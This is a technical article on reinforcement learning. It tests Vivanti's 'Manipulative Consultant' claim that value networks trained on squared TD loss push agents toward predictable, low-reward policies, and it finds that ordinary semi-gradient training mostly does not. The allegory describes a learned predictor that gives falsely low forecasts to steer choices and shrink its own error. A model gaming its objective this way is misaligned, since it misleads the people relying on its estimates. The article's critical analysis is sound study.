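# Why learned value estimators can prefer low-variance policies: squared temporal-difference loss under stochastic rewards

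## Value networks, prediction error and the claim about low-variance policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then produces a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent learns only from the rewards that follow the actions it tries, without the labels of correct actions that supervised learning would provide.

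Many such systems contain a value network, a neural network that predicts how much reward is still to come. Training adjusts this network to reduce its squared prediction error. In 2019 Refael Vivanti and colleagues argued that this can work against the agent's task. Where rewards are random, predictions are more accurate if the agent behaves predictably, so, they claimed, training draws the agent toward behaviour that is easy to predict but earns little reward. Whether this argument holds depends on how value networks learn and on what "prediction" means.

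### Return and value

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. It can fix one action for each state or give each action a probability. The usual yardstick for a policy is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to a return of 10; with $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. The environment and the policy may both be random, which makes the return random too, so the standard objective is the expected return, its average over all possible outcomes. This objective doesn't penalize variance, so two policies with the same expected return are equally good by this standard, even if one's returns vary much more. A designer may want a cautious agent and build caution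 into the objective, but otherwise an agent that gives up expected return for steadier rewards is making a mistake.

The value function of a policy $\pi$ is the expected return from a given starting point. It comes in two forms, one for states and one for actions in states:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

Values at neighbouring moments hang together. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

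$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{t+1} + \gamma V^\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s]$$

### The temporal-difference error

That last equation gives the agent a way to correct its estimates after every step, without waiting to see how the whole episode turns out. Write $V$ for the current estimate. After one step the agent knows the reward it received and can look up its estimate for the new state. The temporal-difference (TD) error compares the two together with the earlier estimate:

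$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

Suppose the estimate for the current state is 10, the agent receives a reward of 2, and the estimate for the next state is 9. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $2 + 0.9 \times 9 = 10.1$. The TD error is $10.1 - 10 = 0.1$, so the outcome was slightly better than predicted, and the learning rule moves the old estimate a little way toward the target.

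Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, trace the temporal-difference error to a 1988 paper by Richard Sutton and point out that the paper defines it in two ways. The first is the difference between target and prediction, as above, and the second is the change in the prediction from one update to the next, divided by the step size. The two are equal when the agent keeps its estimates in a table, but they diverge when it uses a neural network. The argument about low-variance policies concerns the first definition, because deep reinforcement learning minimises the square of that difference.

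Q-learning applies the same correction to the values of actions. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for each action in each state, and after each step it computes

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(S_{t+1}, a') - Q(S_t, A_t), \qquad Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size such as 0.1. Only the entry for the action just taken changes. To act, the agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and now and then, say one time in ten, picks at random, a rule with the name epsilon-greedy. Under suitable conditions, which include trying every action again and again, the table converges to the values of the best possible policy.

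A table is useless when the state is a camera image, since the agent will hardly ever see the same image twice. The Deep Q-Network (DQN) of 2013 put a neural network in its place, and according to *SPOTting the Future* (2026) it reached human-level performance on Atari video games from raw input. Its training minimises the squared TD loss, the average squared TD error over a batch of $B$ stored transitions:

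$$L(w) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\Big(R_j + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_w(S'_j, a') - Q_w(S_j, A_j)\Big)^2$$

Here $w$ is the network's weights, and each transition consists of a state $S_j$, an action $A_j$, a reward $R_j$ and a next state $S'_j$. Each training step changes the weights slightly in a direction meant to lower $L$. Rojas and Lee include an extra factor of one half in the formula, which does not change which weights minimize it. The weights appear in both the prediction and the target, and much of the dispute over Vivanti's claim depends on whether the training step accounts for both.

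### Who uses the estimates

In DQN the value network is also the decision-maker, because the agent simply takes the action with the highest estimate. Policy-based methods instead adjust the policy directly. Actor-critic methods combine the two, with one component, the actor, that holds the policy and another, the critic, that estimates values. In deep reinforcement learning the critic is a value network. The idea goes back to a pole-balancing system that Andrew Barto and colleagues built in 1983. The actor's update rule, as it stands in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is

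$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_a\, \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

with $\theta$ for the actor's weights and $\alpha_a$ for its step size. In words: if the TD error is positive, the action turned out better than the critic expected and the actor becomes more likely to repeat it; if negative, less likely. So the actor learns from the TD error with its sign, while the critic learns by making the square of the same number small. A large positive surprise is good news for the actor's choice and a large error for the critic, and it is this difference that the argument exploits.

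Unusually for a predictor, the critic also influences the data it learns from. Its estimates shape what the actor does, and *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) notes that the actor collects the data on which both train. The loop is even tighter in DQN, where a single network estimates the values used to choose actions, and those actions produce most of its future training data.

Value networks are a standard part of PPO, SAC and A3C, three widely used actor-critic algorithms. However, *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) lists several newer methods for training reasoning models, including GRPO and RLOO, that have no critic. An argument about the loss used to train a value network does not directly apply to those methods.

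### Two arms

The simplest task for testing the claim is a two-armed bandit, which has one state and two actions. The agent pulls the left or right arm, receives a reward, and the episode ends. The left arm always gives a reward of 0, while the right arm gives a random reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 2.5.

The mean $\mu = \mathbb{E}[R]$ of a random reward is its average over many draws. The variance $\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^2]$ is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is its square root. For example, the right arm could pay 3.5 or −1.5 with equal probability. Its mean is then 1, and both outcomes are 2.5 away from the mean, so its variance is $2.5^2 = 6.25$. The left arm has mean 0 and variance 0.

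In the coin version, the right arm does worse than the left on half of all pulls. Over a hundred pulls, though, its total reward averages 100, with a standard deviation of 25, while the left arm's total is always 0. The right arm is therefore better by the standard objective. "Always pull left" is a low-variance policy, meaning that its rewards vary little around their mean. Because that mean is also low, Vivanti would call the policy "boring".

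Each pull ends the episode, so there is no next state and the TD error reduces to $R - Q(a)$, the reward minus the estimate for the arm just pulled.

### The manipulative consultant

Vivanti and colleagues began in 2019 with the brittleness of deep reinforcement learning. Agents that have mastered a task sometimes get worse with further training, results depend heavily on the initial weights, and in some runs the loss keeps improving while the agent's performance declines. Vivanti and colleagues attributed these problems partly to differences in reward variance between parts of the environment, and described two ways such differences could do harm. The first is the Boring Areas Trap, which Vivanti renamed the Boring Policy Trap in 2021. An agent settles on a low-variance action after bad luck elsewhere and stays there because its estimate of that action's value rarely changes. The second,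 called the Manipulative Consultant, concerns the value network.

The name comes from an allegory. A client hires a consultant to forecast what each investment will earn, follows the forecasts, and pays the consultant according to their accuracy. The client sees returns only on the investments actually made, so only those forecasts can be checked. Suppose the choice is between a savings account and a fund that earns more on average but varies from year to year. The consultant can forecast the savings account's return exactly, but even a perfect estimate of the fund's average return will be far off in most years, and each miss reduces the consultant's pay. A consultant who cares only about the fee can therefore earn more by giving a falsely low forecast for the fund. The client then keeps the money in the savings account, where the forecasts are accurate, and never tests the false forecast,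 so it doesn't reduce the consultant's pay.

In this analogy, the value network is the consultant, the squared TD loss is the deduction from its fee, and the client is whatever turns estimates into actions. The client is the rule that picks the highest estimate in DQN, and the actor in an actor-critic method. Vivanti and colleagues worked mainly with Q-learning and DQN. They said they believed, but did not test, that actor-critic algorithms such as A2C and PPO have the same problem, although the critic in those algorithms would have to influence actions through a separate network.

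Vivanti and colleagues drew their evidence for the consultant problem from a two-armed bandit much like the one above. They ran many epsilon-greedy Q-learning agents and compared the average loss of agents that chose the noisier arm, which had the higher mean reward, with that of agents that chose the boring arm. The agents on the noisy arm had the higher loss, and the gap widened as random exploration decreased. An agent stuck on the boring arm thus showed a falling loss, which looks like learning, while its rewards did not improve. However, these agents stored their values in a table and had no network that trained on the loss. Vivanti and colleagues acknowledged that the loss could not affect the policy in this experiment and that the curves showed only that the difference in loss exists.

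Vivanti repeated the argument in a more general form in 2021. Any method that must choose between policies from rewards alone is in effect solving a bandit problem in which each policy is an arm. Vivanti claimed that current algorithms often fail at this problem when the policies differ in variance. The remedy in both versions was to add noise to the steadier rewards until the variances match.

### Three steps

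The allegory persuades partly because consultants have motives. A value network has weights and a training rule, and no interest in its fee. To be true of a network, the story has to work as a chain of statements about losses and updates:

1. When a value network has learned the correct mean, its expected squared TD loss does not fall to zero. What remains, the loss floor, equals the variance of the reward.
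2. The loss is therefore lower when the agent follows a low-variance policy.
3. Training reduces the loss, and therefore moves the agent to such a policy even when it pays less.

The first two statements can be shown with arithmetic on the two arms. A fitted network predicts 0 for the left arm and 1 for the right. Its predictions for the left arm are always right, so the loss floor there is 0. On the right arm, each coin toss lands 2.5 above or below the prediction, so the loss floor is 6.25. If the agent explores by pulling a random arm one time in ten and otherwise prefers the right arm, 95 per cent of its pulls go to the right arm and its average loss is about 5.9. If it otherwise prefers the left arm, 5 per cent of its pulls go to the right arm and its average loss is about 0.3. As exploration decreases, the two averages approach 6.25 and 0, which is the widening gap that Vivanti and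 colleagues saw in their curves.

Comparing two end states cannot show that training moves the agent from one to the other, even if one has a lower loss. Finding an agent on the left arm is not enough either, because an unlucky run of rewards can put it there without the loss contributing. For the consultant story to be true of the two arms, training on the squared TD loss must push the network's estimate for the right arm from its correct value of 1 to below 0.

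## Why a fitted value network's loss equals the reward variance

In the two-armed bandit, each pull ended the episode, so we could calculate the loss floor without the value of a next state. Most tasks last many steps, so their targets also include an estimate of future rewards. Vivanti (2021), in *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?*, derived the floor for such tasks in four lines.

### The derivation

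The first line is the TD error for action values. Vivanti subtracts the target from the estimate, the reverse of the usual order, which makes no difference after squaring:

$$\delta = Q(S_t,A_t) - \Big(R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(S_{t+1},a)\Big)$$

For the second line Vivanti supposes that the network is fully trained. Write $\bar R_k$ for the mean of the reward $R_k$. The estimate for the current action then equals the discounted sum of all mean rewards from now on, and the estimate for the next state equals the same kind of sum, begun one step later:

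$$\delta = \big(\bar R_{t+1} + \gamma \bar R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 \bar R_{t+3} + \dots\big) - \Big(R_{t+1} + \gamma\big(\bar R_{t+2} + \gamma \bar R_{t+3} + \dots\big)\Big)$$

Multiplying out the last bracket turns it into $\gamma \bar R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 \bar R_{t+3} + \dots$, so every future term occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel. Only the immediate reward remains, as a mean in the estimate and as an actual amount in the target:

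$$\delta = \bar R_{t+1} - R_{t+1}$$

The expected square of this difference is the variance of the reward, which gives the fourth line:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathrm{Var}(R_{t+1})$$

We can check this on Vivanti's own version of the two-armed task, where the pulls go on forever and the discount factor is 0.95. Pulling right every time is worth $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, so the target after one pull is the reward plus $0.95 \times 20 = 19$. A reward of 3.5 gives a target of 22.5 and a reward of −1.5 gives 17.5. Both differ from the estimate of 20 by 2.5, so the expected squared error is 6.25, as it was when each pull ended the episode. An agent that always pulls left has an estimate and a target of 0, so it has no error.

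### What has to hold for the terms to cancel

Vivanti states two conditions, a fully trained network and random rewards, but the cancellation works only if "fully trained" means that the network's estimates are exactly right for both the action just taken and the state that follows. An error in either estimate leaves a remainder.

The result also requires deterministic transitions, meaning that the current state and action determine the next state. Only then do the two sums contain the same mean rewards and cancel. If the next state is random, the current estimate averages over all possible next states, while the target uses the value of the one that occurred. The future terms then don't cancel, and the floor is no longer the reward variance.

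When a critic estimates the value of a state, rather than of an action in a state, the agent's choice of action also adds to its error. Suppose an agent pulls each arm half the time and each pull ends the episode. There is only one state, and its correct value is 0.5. Even if the right arm always gave a reward of exactly 1, every reward would differ from that value by 0.5. With the right arm's actual variable rewards, the lowest possible expected loss is 3.375, which is the average of the two arms' variances (3.125) plus the variance from the random choice between them (0.25).

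### The general decomposition

A more general formula covers all these cases. Write $Y = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1})$ for the target and $m$ for its mean when the agent is in state $s$. The TD error is $(Y - m) + (m - V(s))$. Squaring this produces a cross-term, $2(m - V(s))(Y - m)$, which averages to zero because $Y$ lies above and below its own mean in equal measure. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - V(s))^2\big] = \big(m - V(s)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

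The gap $m - V(s)$ is the Bellman error, the difference between the average target and the estimate. If the estimate for the right arm is 0.4 instead of 1, the expected squared error is 0.36 + 6.25 = 6.61. Better estimation can remove the 0.36, but the reward variance of 6.25 remains as long as the agent pulls that arm. Whether training acts on the variance depends on the form of the update.

The variance term can be much larger than the Bellman error term. Kobeissi and Bach (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Continuous Time and State in the Stochastic Setting*, studied a state that drifts and fluctuates randomly in continuous time while a learner observes it at short intervals $\Delta t$. The random part of the movement over one interval is of order $\sqrt{\Delta t}$. They divide the TD error by $\Delta t$ to measure it per unit of time, so its variance grows in proportion to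 $1/\Delta t$, while the Bellman error approaches a finite limit. Observing the state ten times as often therefore makes the variance term about ten times as large. This doesn't happen if the value estimate is the same in every state, because movement then doesn't change the estimate.

The variance of the target itself has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(R_{t+1}) + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V(S_{t+1})\big) + 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(R_{t+1}, V(S_{t+1})\big)$$

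Vivanti's result is the case where the last two parts are zero and the estimate is exact. In many tasks the middle part dominates. In a board game with a reward only at the end, most moves have no reward variance, but an unexpected reply from the opponent can greatly change the position's value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through the pure form of this case, in which the state and action determine the reward. The floor is then the discount factor squared times the variance of the next state's value. The note calls this term "not a harmless constant" because it depends on the value estimates themselves, and some training rules turn that dependence into bias.

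The covariance measures whether high rewards tend to come with good next states. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) note in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it is zero when the reward depends only on the state and the action, and they expect it to be positive in most other cases. It can change the floor substantially. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the reward is 1 or −1, the next state has a value of either 10 or 8, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the higher reward always leads to the better state, the possible targets are 10 and 6.2, and the floor is 3.61. If a separate toss picks the next state, the floor is 1.81. If the higher reward always leads to the worse state, as when a large catch today leaves fewer fish for tomorrow, the targets are 8.2 and 8, and the floor is 0.01.

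The reward variance is 1 in all three versions. A policy with noisy rewards can therefore have a minimum loss near zero, and a policy with constant rewards can have a high one. Vivanti classifies policies as boring or interesting by the mean and variance of their rewards, but outside bandits and similar tasks, that variance does not reliably predict the loss.

The floor also depends on how the designer builds the target. Romoff and colleagues replace the received reward with an estimate of its mean. Averaging $N$ independent rewards for the same transition divides the reward part of the variance by $N$, so with 25 samples the right arm's floor would fall from 6.25 to 0.25 with no change in the agent's behavior.

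### Shifting and rescaling the rewards

Adding 100 to every reward raises the fitted estimates to 100 and 101 but changes neither arm's floor, because each reward is still the same distance from its mean. Doubling every reward doubles those distances, so one arm's floor stays at 0 and the other's quadruples from 6.25 to 25. Counting rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies the loss by 10,000 without changing the task.

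Squared losses are therefore hard to compare across tasks. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) found that the loss differed by up to ten orders of magnitude between Atari games and could change greatly during training on a single game. They attribute this to differences in reward size, reward frequency, episode length and discounting. They also expect errors to approach zero if the network is large enough and the data distribution stops changing, but by the decomposition above, this can happen only where the target has no variance left.

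Schaul and colleagues also point out that when episodes end at varying times, adding a constant offset to the rewards makes a state's value depend on how many steps remain. For example, if a task without discounting gives a reward of 0 on every step and ends with probability one tenth after each, its floor is 0. Adding 100 to every reward raises the correct value to 1,000, because an episode lasts ten steps on average. The target is then 1,100 if the episode continues and 100 if it ends, which gives a floor of 90,000. The reward still has no variance, so the whole floor comes from uncertainty about when the episode will end.

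### Targets that look further ahead

The one-step target replaces everything after the next reward with an estimate. A value network can instead train on the full return that actually followed. The fitted estimate is the same, but the target now includes the randomness of every later reward. For independent rewards with variance $\sigma^2$, the variances add up, each with the square of its discount:

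$$\mathrm{Var}(G_t) = \sigma^2 + \gamma^2\sigma^2 + \gamma^4\sigma^2 + \dots = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

For an agent that keeps pulling right with a discount factor of 0.95, this comes to 6.25/0.0975, or about 64. That is about ten times the one-step floor, even though the policy, rewards and correct estimate are the same. The left arm's floor is still 0, so the gap between the two policies also grows about tenfold.

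Many algorithms use the λ-return, a target between these extremes that blends the estimated and the sampled future in proportions set by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. It is the one-step target at $\lambda = 0$ and the full return at $\lambda = 1$. *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) proves a formula for its variance in which $\gamma\lambda$ replaces $\gamma$. For the right arm with the common setting $\lambda = 0.9$, the floor is $6.25/(1 - 0.855^2)$, or about 23.

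### Learning the variance from squared errors

An exact relation connects the one-step floors to the variance of the full return. When the values are correct, the return's distance from its mean splits into the present TD error and the discounted distance that builds up later:

$$G_t - V(S_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\big(G_{t+1} - V(S_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the target minus the estimate again. Squaring both sides produces a cross-term that averages to zero, because once the agent has reached the next state, the return from there is as likely to surprise it upward as downward on balance, whatever the size of the last error. Writing $U(s)$ for the variance of the return from state $s$, this leaves

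$$U(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta_t^2 + \gamma^2\,U(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\big]$$

This equation has the same form as the one for values in ordinary TD learning, with $\delta_t^2$ replacing the reward and $\gamma^2$ replacing the discount factor. Sherstan, Ashley and colleagues (2018) turned the equation into an algorithm in *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods for Estimating the Variance of the Return*. One TD learner estimates the values. A second learner receives the first one's squared TD errors as its rewards, discounts them by $\gamma^2$, and learns the variance of the return. On the right arm, its estimate settles where $U = 6.25 + 0.9025\,U$, which gives the 64 found above. They credit the simplest version of the method to Sato and colleagues in 2001.

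The older, indirect approach estimates the average of the squared return and subtracts the square of the average return. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2016), in *Learning the Variance of the Reward-To-Go*, extended TD learning to return variance and tested their methods on option pricing. Sherstan and colleagues compared a later indirect method with their direct one on a chain of four states whose rewards had mean 1 and variance 1. When the value learner's step size was ten times the squared-return learner's, the square of the estimated average return grew faster than the estimate of the average squared return. The indirect variance estimates therefore fell well below zero at first, which is impossible for a variance, while the direct estimates rose smoothly to the correct values.

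In a randomly generated task, Sherstan and colleagues also tested inaccurate values by shifting each state's value estimate by a random amount and holding it fixed. The direct method's variance estimates then tended to be too high. The indirect method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied much more, so their mean squared error was larger. The direct method's overestimates fit the decomposition, in which any Bellman error adds its square to the expected squared TD error.

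When a network trains on full returns, its expected squared error is the variance of the return plus the squared bias of the estimate. Because an agent cannot perceive its own bias, Bennett (2021), in *Estimating Variance of Returns using Temporal Difference Methods*, prefers to read the learned quantity as the variance "as experienced by the agent".

Designers use such variance estimates deliberately, by adding a rule that feeds the variance into the agent's decisions or settings. They can subtract a penalty for variance from the objective to make the agent cautious, or use the estimate to adjust $\lambda$ or the amount of exploration during training.

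### The measured difference between the arms

In *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*, Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019) found evidence that the loss differs by arm when they ran 100 simulated agents on the bandit with endless pulls. The rewards came from normal distributions with means 0 and 1 and standard deviations 0 and 2.5, the step size was 0.05, and exploration decayed slowly. The loss curve for agents that currently preferred one arm diverged from the curve for agents that currently preferred the other.

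The label on these curves is "mean loss", but the quantity that Vivanti and colleagues define for the plot is the size of the Q-learning update:

$$|Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}}| = \alpha\,|\delta|$$

The plotted quantity is the absolute TD error times the step size, whereas DQN minimises the squared TD error. For a fitted estimate of the right arm, the absolute error averages about 2, so the plotted quantity should be near 0.1, while the squared loss would be 6.25. For the left arm, both are 0. The curves have the same order under either measure, but their proportions can differ a lot. In another experiment, Vivanti and colleagues gave the arms standard deviations of 0.5 and 7. With fitted estimates, the update sizes would differ by a factor of 14 and the squared losses by a factor of 196.

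The agents' starting estimates also complicate the comparison with the theoretical floors. Vivanti and colleagues set them to 20 for the right arm and 0 for the left and described both as optimal. Zero is the value of pulling left forever, but the Q-learning target assumes the best available action from the next step on, so one left pull followed by right pulls is worth $0.95 \times 20 = 19$. Under their printed update rule, the first exploratory left pull would therefore have a TD error of 19. An agent that prefers the right arm would reach zero error on the left only after its estimate for the left arm had risen from 0 to 19.

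## What an ordinary training step does with the variance term

In a bandit, a low-variance policy has a lower loss floor. Vivanti argued from this in 2021 that once a network fits the best policy exactly, the loss can fall further only if the agent switches to a worse policy. The arithmetic is right, but whether training causes that switch depends on which way each update moves the estimates.

### The average update on given data

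DQN and most actor-critic methods use a semi-gradient update. The program computes the target, treats it as a fixed number, and changes the weights so that the estimate moves toward it:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\nabla_w Q_w(S_t, A_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla_w Q_w$ gives the change in the estimate for a small change in each weight. Once the state and action are known, the TD error is the only random part of the update. If $m$ is the mean target for that state and action, the average change in the weights is

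$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta w \mid s,a] = \alpha\,\big(m - Q_w(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_w Q_w(s,a)$$

An ordinary training step holds the target fixed, so only the Bellman error part of the expected loss changes with the weights. The variance term has no gradient, so training cannot reduce it by changing the estimate.

With a step size of 0.1, a reward of 3.5 raises the right arm's estimate from its correct value of 1 to 1.25, and a reward of −1.5 lowers it to 0.75, so on average it stays at 1. If the estimate is 0.4, the same two rewards move it to 0.71 or 0.21, for an average of 0.46, which is closer to 1. Ten times as much noise would give the same averages. The average update therefore doesn't move the estimate from 1 to below 0, which would have to happen for the consultant story to be true.

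Two recent papers on language models derive the same result for critics that train on full returns. *TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) shows that the gradient is twice the difference between the estimate and the mean return, so it is zero at the true value. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang et al., 2026) adds that the variance affects the size of the updates, because the expected squared length of the gradient is proportional to the squared prediction error plus the return variance. Noisy returns therefore produce large steps with no preferred direction. The paper checks this at three points during training on coding problems, using 512 responses each time. Prompts with more variable returns tended to produce larger critic gradients, and the pattern was stronger later in training. Dividing each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its returns largely removed the difference, without changing the prediction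 that minimises the loss.

Random updates can still push the right arm's estimate below 0. This is the Boring Policy Trap, which can occur without a neural network or a loss function. In longer tasks, the target's variance also depends on the next state's estimated value, which the weights control. Residual-gradient updates include this dependence in the gradient, while semi-gradient updates ignore it.

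### The missing policy term

The analysis so far takes the data as given, but the consultant in the allegory profits by influencing which forecasts the client tests. To include that influence, the loss has to be an average over the actions that the network itself brings about. For the bandit, with $\pi_w(a)$ as the probability of pulling arm $a$,

$$L(w) = \sum_a \pi_w(a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R - Q_w(a))^2 \mid a\big]$$

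The weights now appear in both the estimates and the action probabilities, so the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_w L = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\nabla_w Q_w(A)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(A)\big]$$

Gradient descent on the first term gives the ordinary update. Descent on the second, the policy term, makes actions with large squared errors less likely, as the consultant does in the allegory. The actor's update rule has the same form, but it uses the TD error instead of the squared error and makes actions with higher TD errors more likely.

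The size of the policy term is easy to compute if the agent picks arms by a softmax at temperature 1, which makes each arm's probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)}$. With the correct estimates of 0 and 1, the agent pulls right with probability 0.731. Raising the right arm's estimate increases that probability at a rate of $0.731 \times 0.269 = 0.197$. The expected squared errors are 6.25 on the right and 0 on the left, so

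$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q(\text{right})} = 0 + 0.197 \times 6.25 \approx 1.23$$

The ordinary term is zero because the estimate is correct. The derivative for the left arm's estimate is −1.23. A descent step of size 0.1 would lower the right arm's estimate from 1 to 0.88 and raise the left arm's from 0 to 0.12. The probability of pulling right would fall from 73 to 68 per cent, and the loss from 4.57 to 4.27. Both estimates would be wrong, and the agent would earn less. Further small steps would keep lowering the right arm's estimate without limit, and the loss would approach zero.

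DQN and standard actor-critic training do not compute the policy term. The agent has already acted before the update, so the action and reward enter the calculation as fixed data. Automatic differentiation includes the weights' effect on the value estimate, but not their effect on which action the agent chose. A programmer who wanted the policy term would have to add it.

With epsilon-greedy action selection, the policy term would be zero almost everywhere even if a program computed it. A small change in an estimate usually doesn't change which arm has the higher estimate, so the action probabilities stay the same and jump only when the two estimates cross.

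An actor with its own softmax has a gradient through its action probabilities, but on average that gradient increases the probability of the action with the higher mean reward. If the actor pulls right with probability 0.731, its average gradient is the same 0.197 times the difference in mean reward, which is 1, so the update makes the right arm more likely.

### The lowest loss and the path of training

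Vivanti and colleagues claimed in 2019 that a boring policy may be the true global minimum of the value network's loss, while the higher-reward policy is only a local minimum. This is true of the two arms when the loss is averaged over the agent's own actions. With 10 per cent random pulls, correct estimates give a loss of 5.94. If both estimates are close to 0.05, with the left one slightly higher, the agent prefers left and the loss is 0.36.

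The local minimum exists too, at least under the softmax. If the right arm's estimate is near 1 and the left arm's starts below about −3.7, descending the full gradient pushes the left arm's estimate further down. The agent then pulls right almost every time, and the loss approaches 6.25.

Vivanti and colleagues also argued that exploration makes the optimal policy the global minimum of the loss, because an exploring agent tests actions that the network does not recommend. For the two arms, let $u$ be the share of pulls that go to the arm the agent doesn't prefer. Correct estimates then have a loss of $6.25(1-u)$, and the best estimates that favour the left arm have a loss of $6.25u + u(1-u)$. The two losses are equal at $u = 0.48$, so the correct estimates have the lower loss only if more than about 96 per cent of pulls are random.

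However, ordinary training does not descend this loss, so the loss's minimum does not determine where training ends up. Suppose the estimates start at 0 for the left arm and −1 for the right, again with 10 per cent random pulls. The agent prefers the left arm and has an average loss of 0.51. One pull in twenty goes to the right arm, and each such pull moves that arm's estimate toward 1 on average. When the estimate passes 0, the agent switches to the right arm, which is the better policy. Its loss jumps to about 6.9 and then settles at 5.94, more than ten times its starting value.

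DQN's stored data make the consultant's strategy even less effective. The network trains on past transitions, many of them from earlier versions of the policy. If the stored pulls are split evenly between the arms, correct estimates have a loss of 3.125. Lowering the right arm's estimate to −0.1 would make the agent prefer left, but it would raise the loss on the stored data to 3.73, because that data still includes the old pulls of the right arm. Vivanti and colleagues cite the ability to learn from old policies' experience as a reason value networks are popular. As new pulls replace old ones, the mix of data changes and the average loss may fall, but this effect is not part of the update calculation.

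When an action no longer appears in the data, its estimate doesn't affect the loss. If the agent only ever pulls left, the loss is the same whether the estimate for the right arm is −5 or −0.1. The loss therefore has no gradient with respect to that estimate, so training can leave a falsely low value uncorrected, but the loss doesn't push the estimate down. The estimate stays where it is in a table, but in a network it can drift up or down because training on other actions changes shared weights.

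The 2019 experiments could not have shown otherwise. In the bandit experiment, the loss could not affect the policy, as Vivanti and colleagues conceded. They also trained a DQN to drive a simulated car and compared driving times with and without noise added to the rewards, but that comparison cannot show whether any improvement came through the loss.

### Critics with their own network

Vivanti and colleagues conjectured that A2C and PPO have the same problem but did not test this. In these algorithms, the critic affects the actor through the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted for that state. The critic's prediction is a baseline that is subtracted from the outcome. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) explains that subtracting a baseline leaves the average policy update unchanged as long as the baseline's contribution averages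 to zero. A prediction that depends only on the state meets this condition.

In the two-armed task, such a critic therefore cannot steer the actor toward either arm. If it values the single state at 10 instead of 0.73, the average TD errors for both arms fall by the same amount, and the right arm's is still higher by 1. The actor's updates become noisier but still favour the right arm on average. In longer tasks, the advantage can also include the critic's estimate for the next state, so an error in that estimate can bias the actor's updates, but the critic's own updates still move the estimate toward the mean target.

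Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experimental test of the conjecture in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and gave the actor and critic separate networks and optimisers, so the critic could influence the actor only through the advantages. When they added an extra objective to the critic, the data the actor collected usually contained more information relevant to that objective. They conclude that a separate critic biases data collection in favour of its own objective, and that this generally hurts performance.

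This sounds like the manipulative consultant, but they didn't measure reward variance. One of their measures was the mutual information between observations and returns, which is how much an observation reveals about the return that follows. This mutual information rose when they separated the critic from the actor. It would be zero if a policy always earned the same return, so the increase doesn't suggest that agents settled for constant rewards, although it could mean that the agents' returns became easier to predict from their observations.

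### Actors and critics that share weights

Agents that learn from images often use one network for both the actor and the critic, with separate output layers. The gradient of the value loss then changes weights that the policy also uses, so the value loss directly influences behaviour.

The average value gradient through the shared weights is still the average TD error times the gradient of the estimate, so it is zero once the critic is fitted, however noisy the rewards. While the critic is still learning, the gradient changes the shared weights to improve predictions on the current data, which also shifts the policy. The gradient contains no information about whether the shifted policy would earn steadier rewards, so this interference can push the policy in any direction.

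Aitchison and Sweetser (2022), in *DNA*, measured the noise in the policy and value gradients on three Atari games. At the end of training, the noise in the policy gradient was about 220 times the length of the true gradient, compared with 17.5 times for the value gradient. The policy gradient was thus 12.6 times as noisy, and they were concerned that it would disrupt value learning. These ratios alone do not determine which gradient moves the shared weights more, since that also depends on the gradients' sizes and on the coefficient the designer gives each loss.

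In a toy experiment, Aitchison and Sweetser trained networks to fit a sine curve and a cosine curve from noisy samples. As they increased the noise on the sine, a single network trained on both curves eventually got worse at fitting the cosine, while a pair of separate networks did not. The effect did not appear in shallower networks. The experiment involved no actions or rewards, so noise in one task can make a network worse at another without any preference for predictable behaviour.

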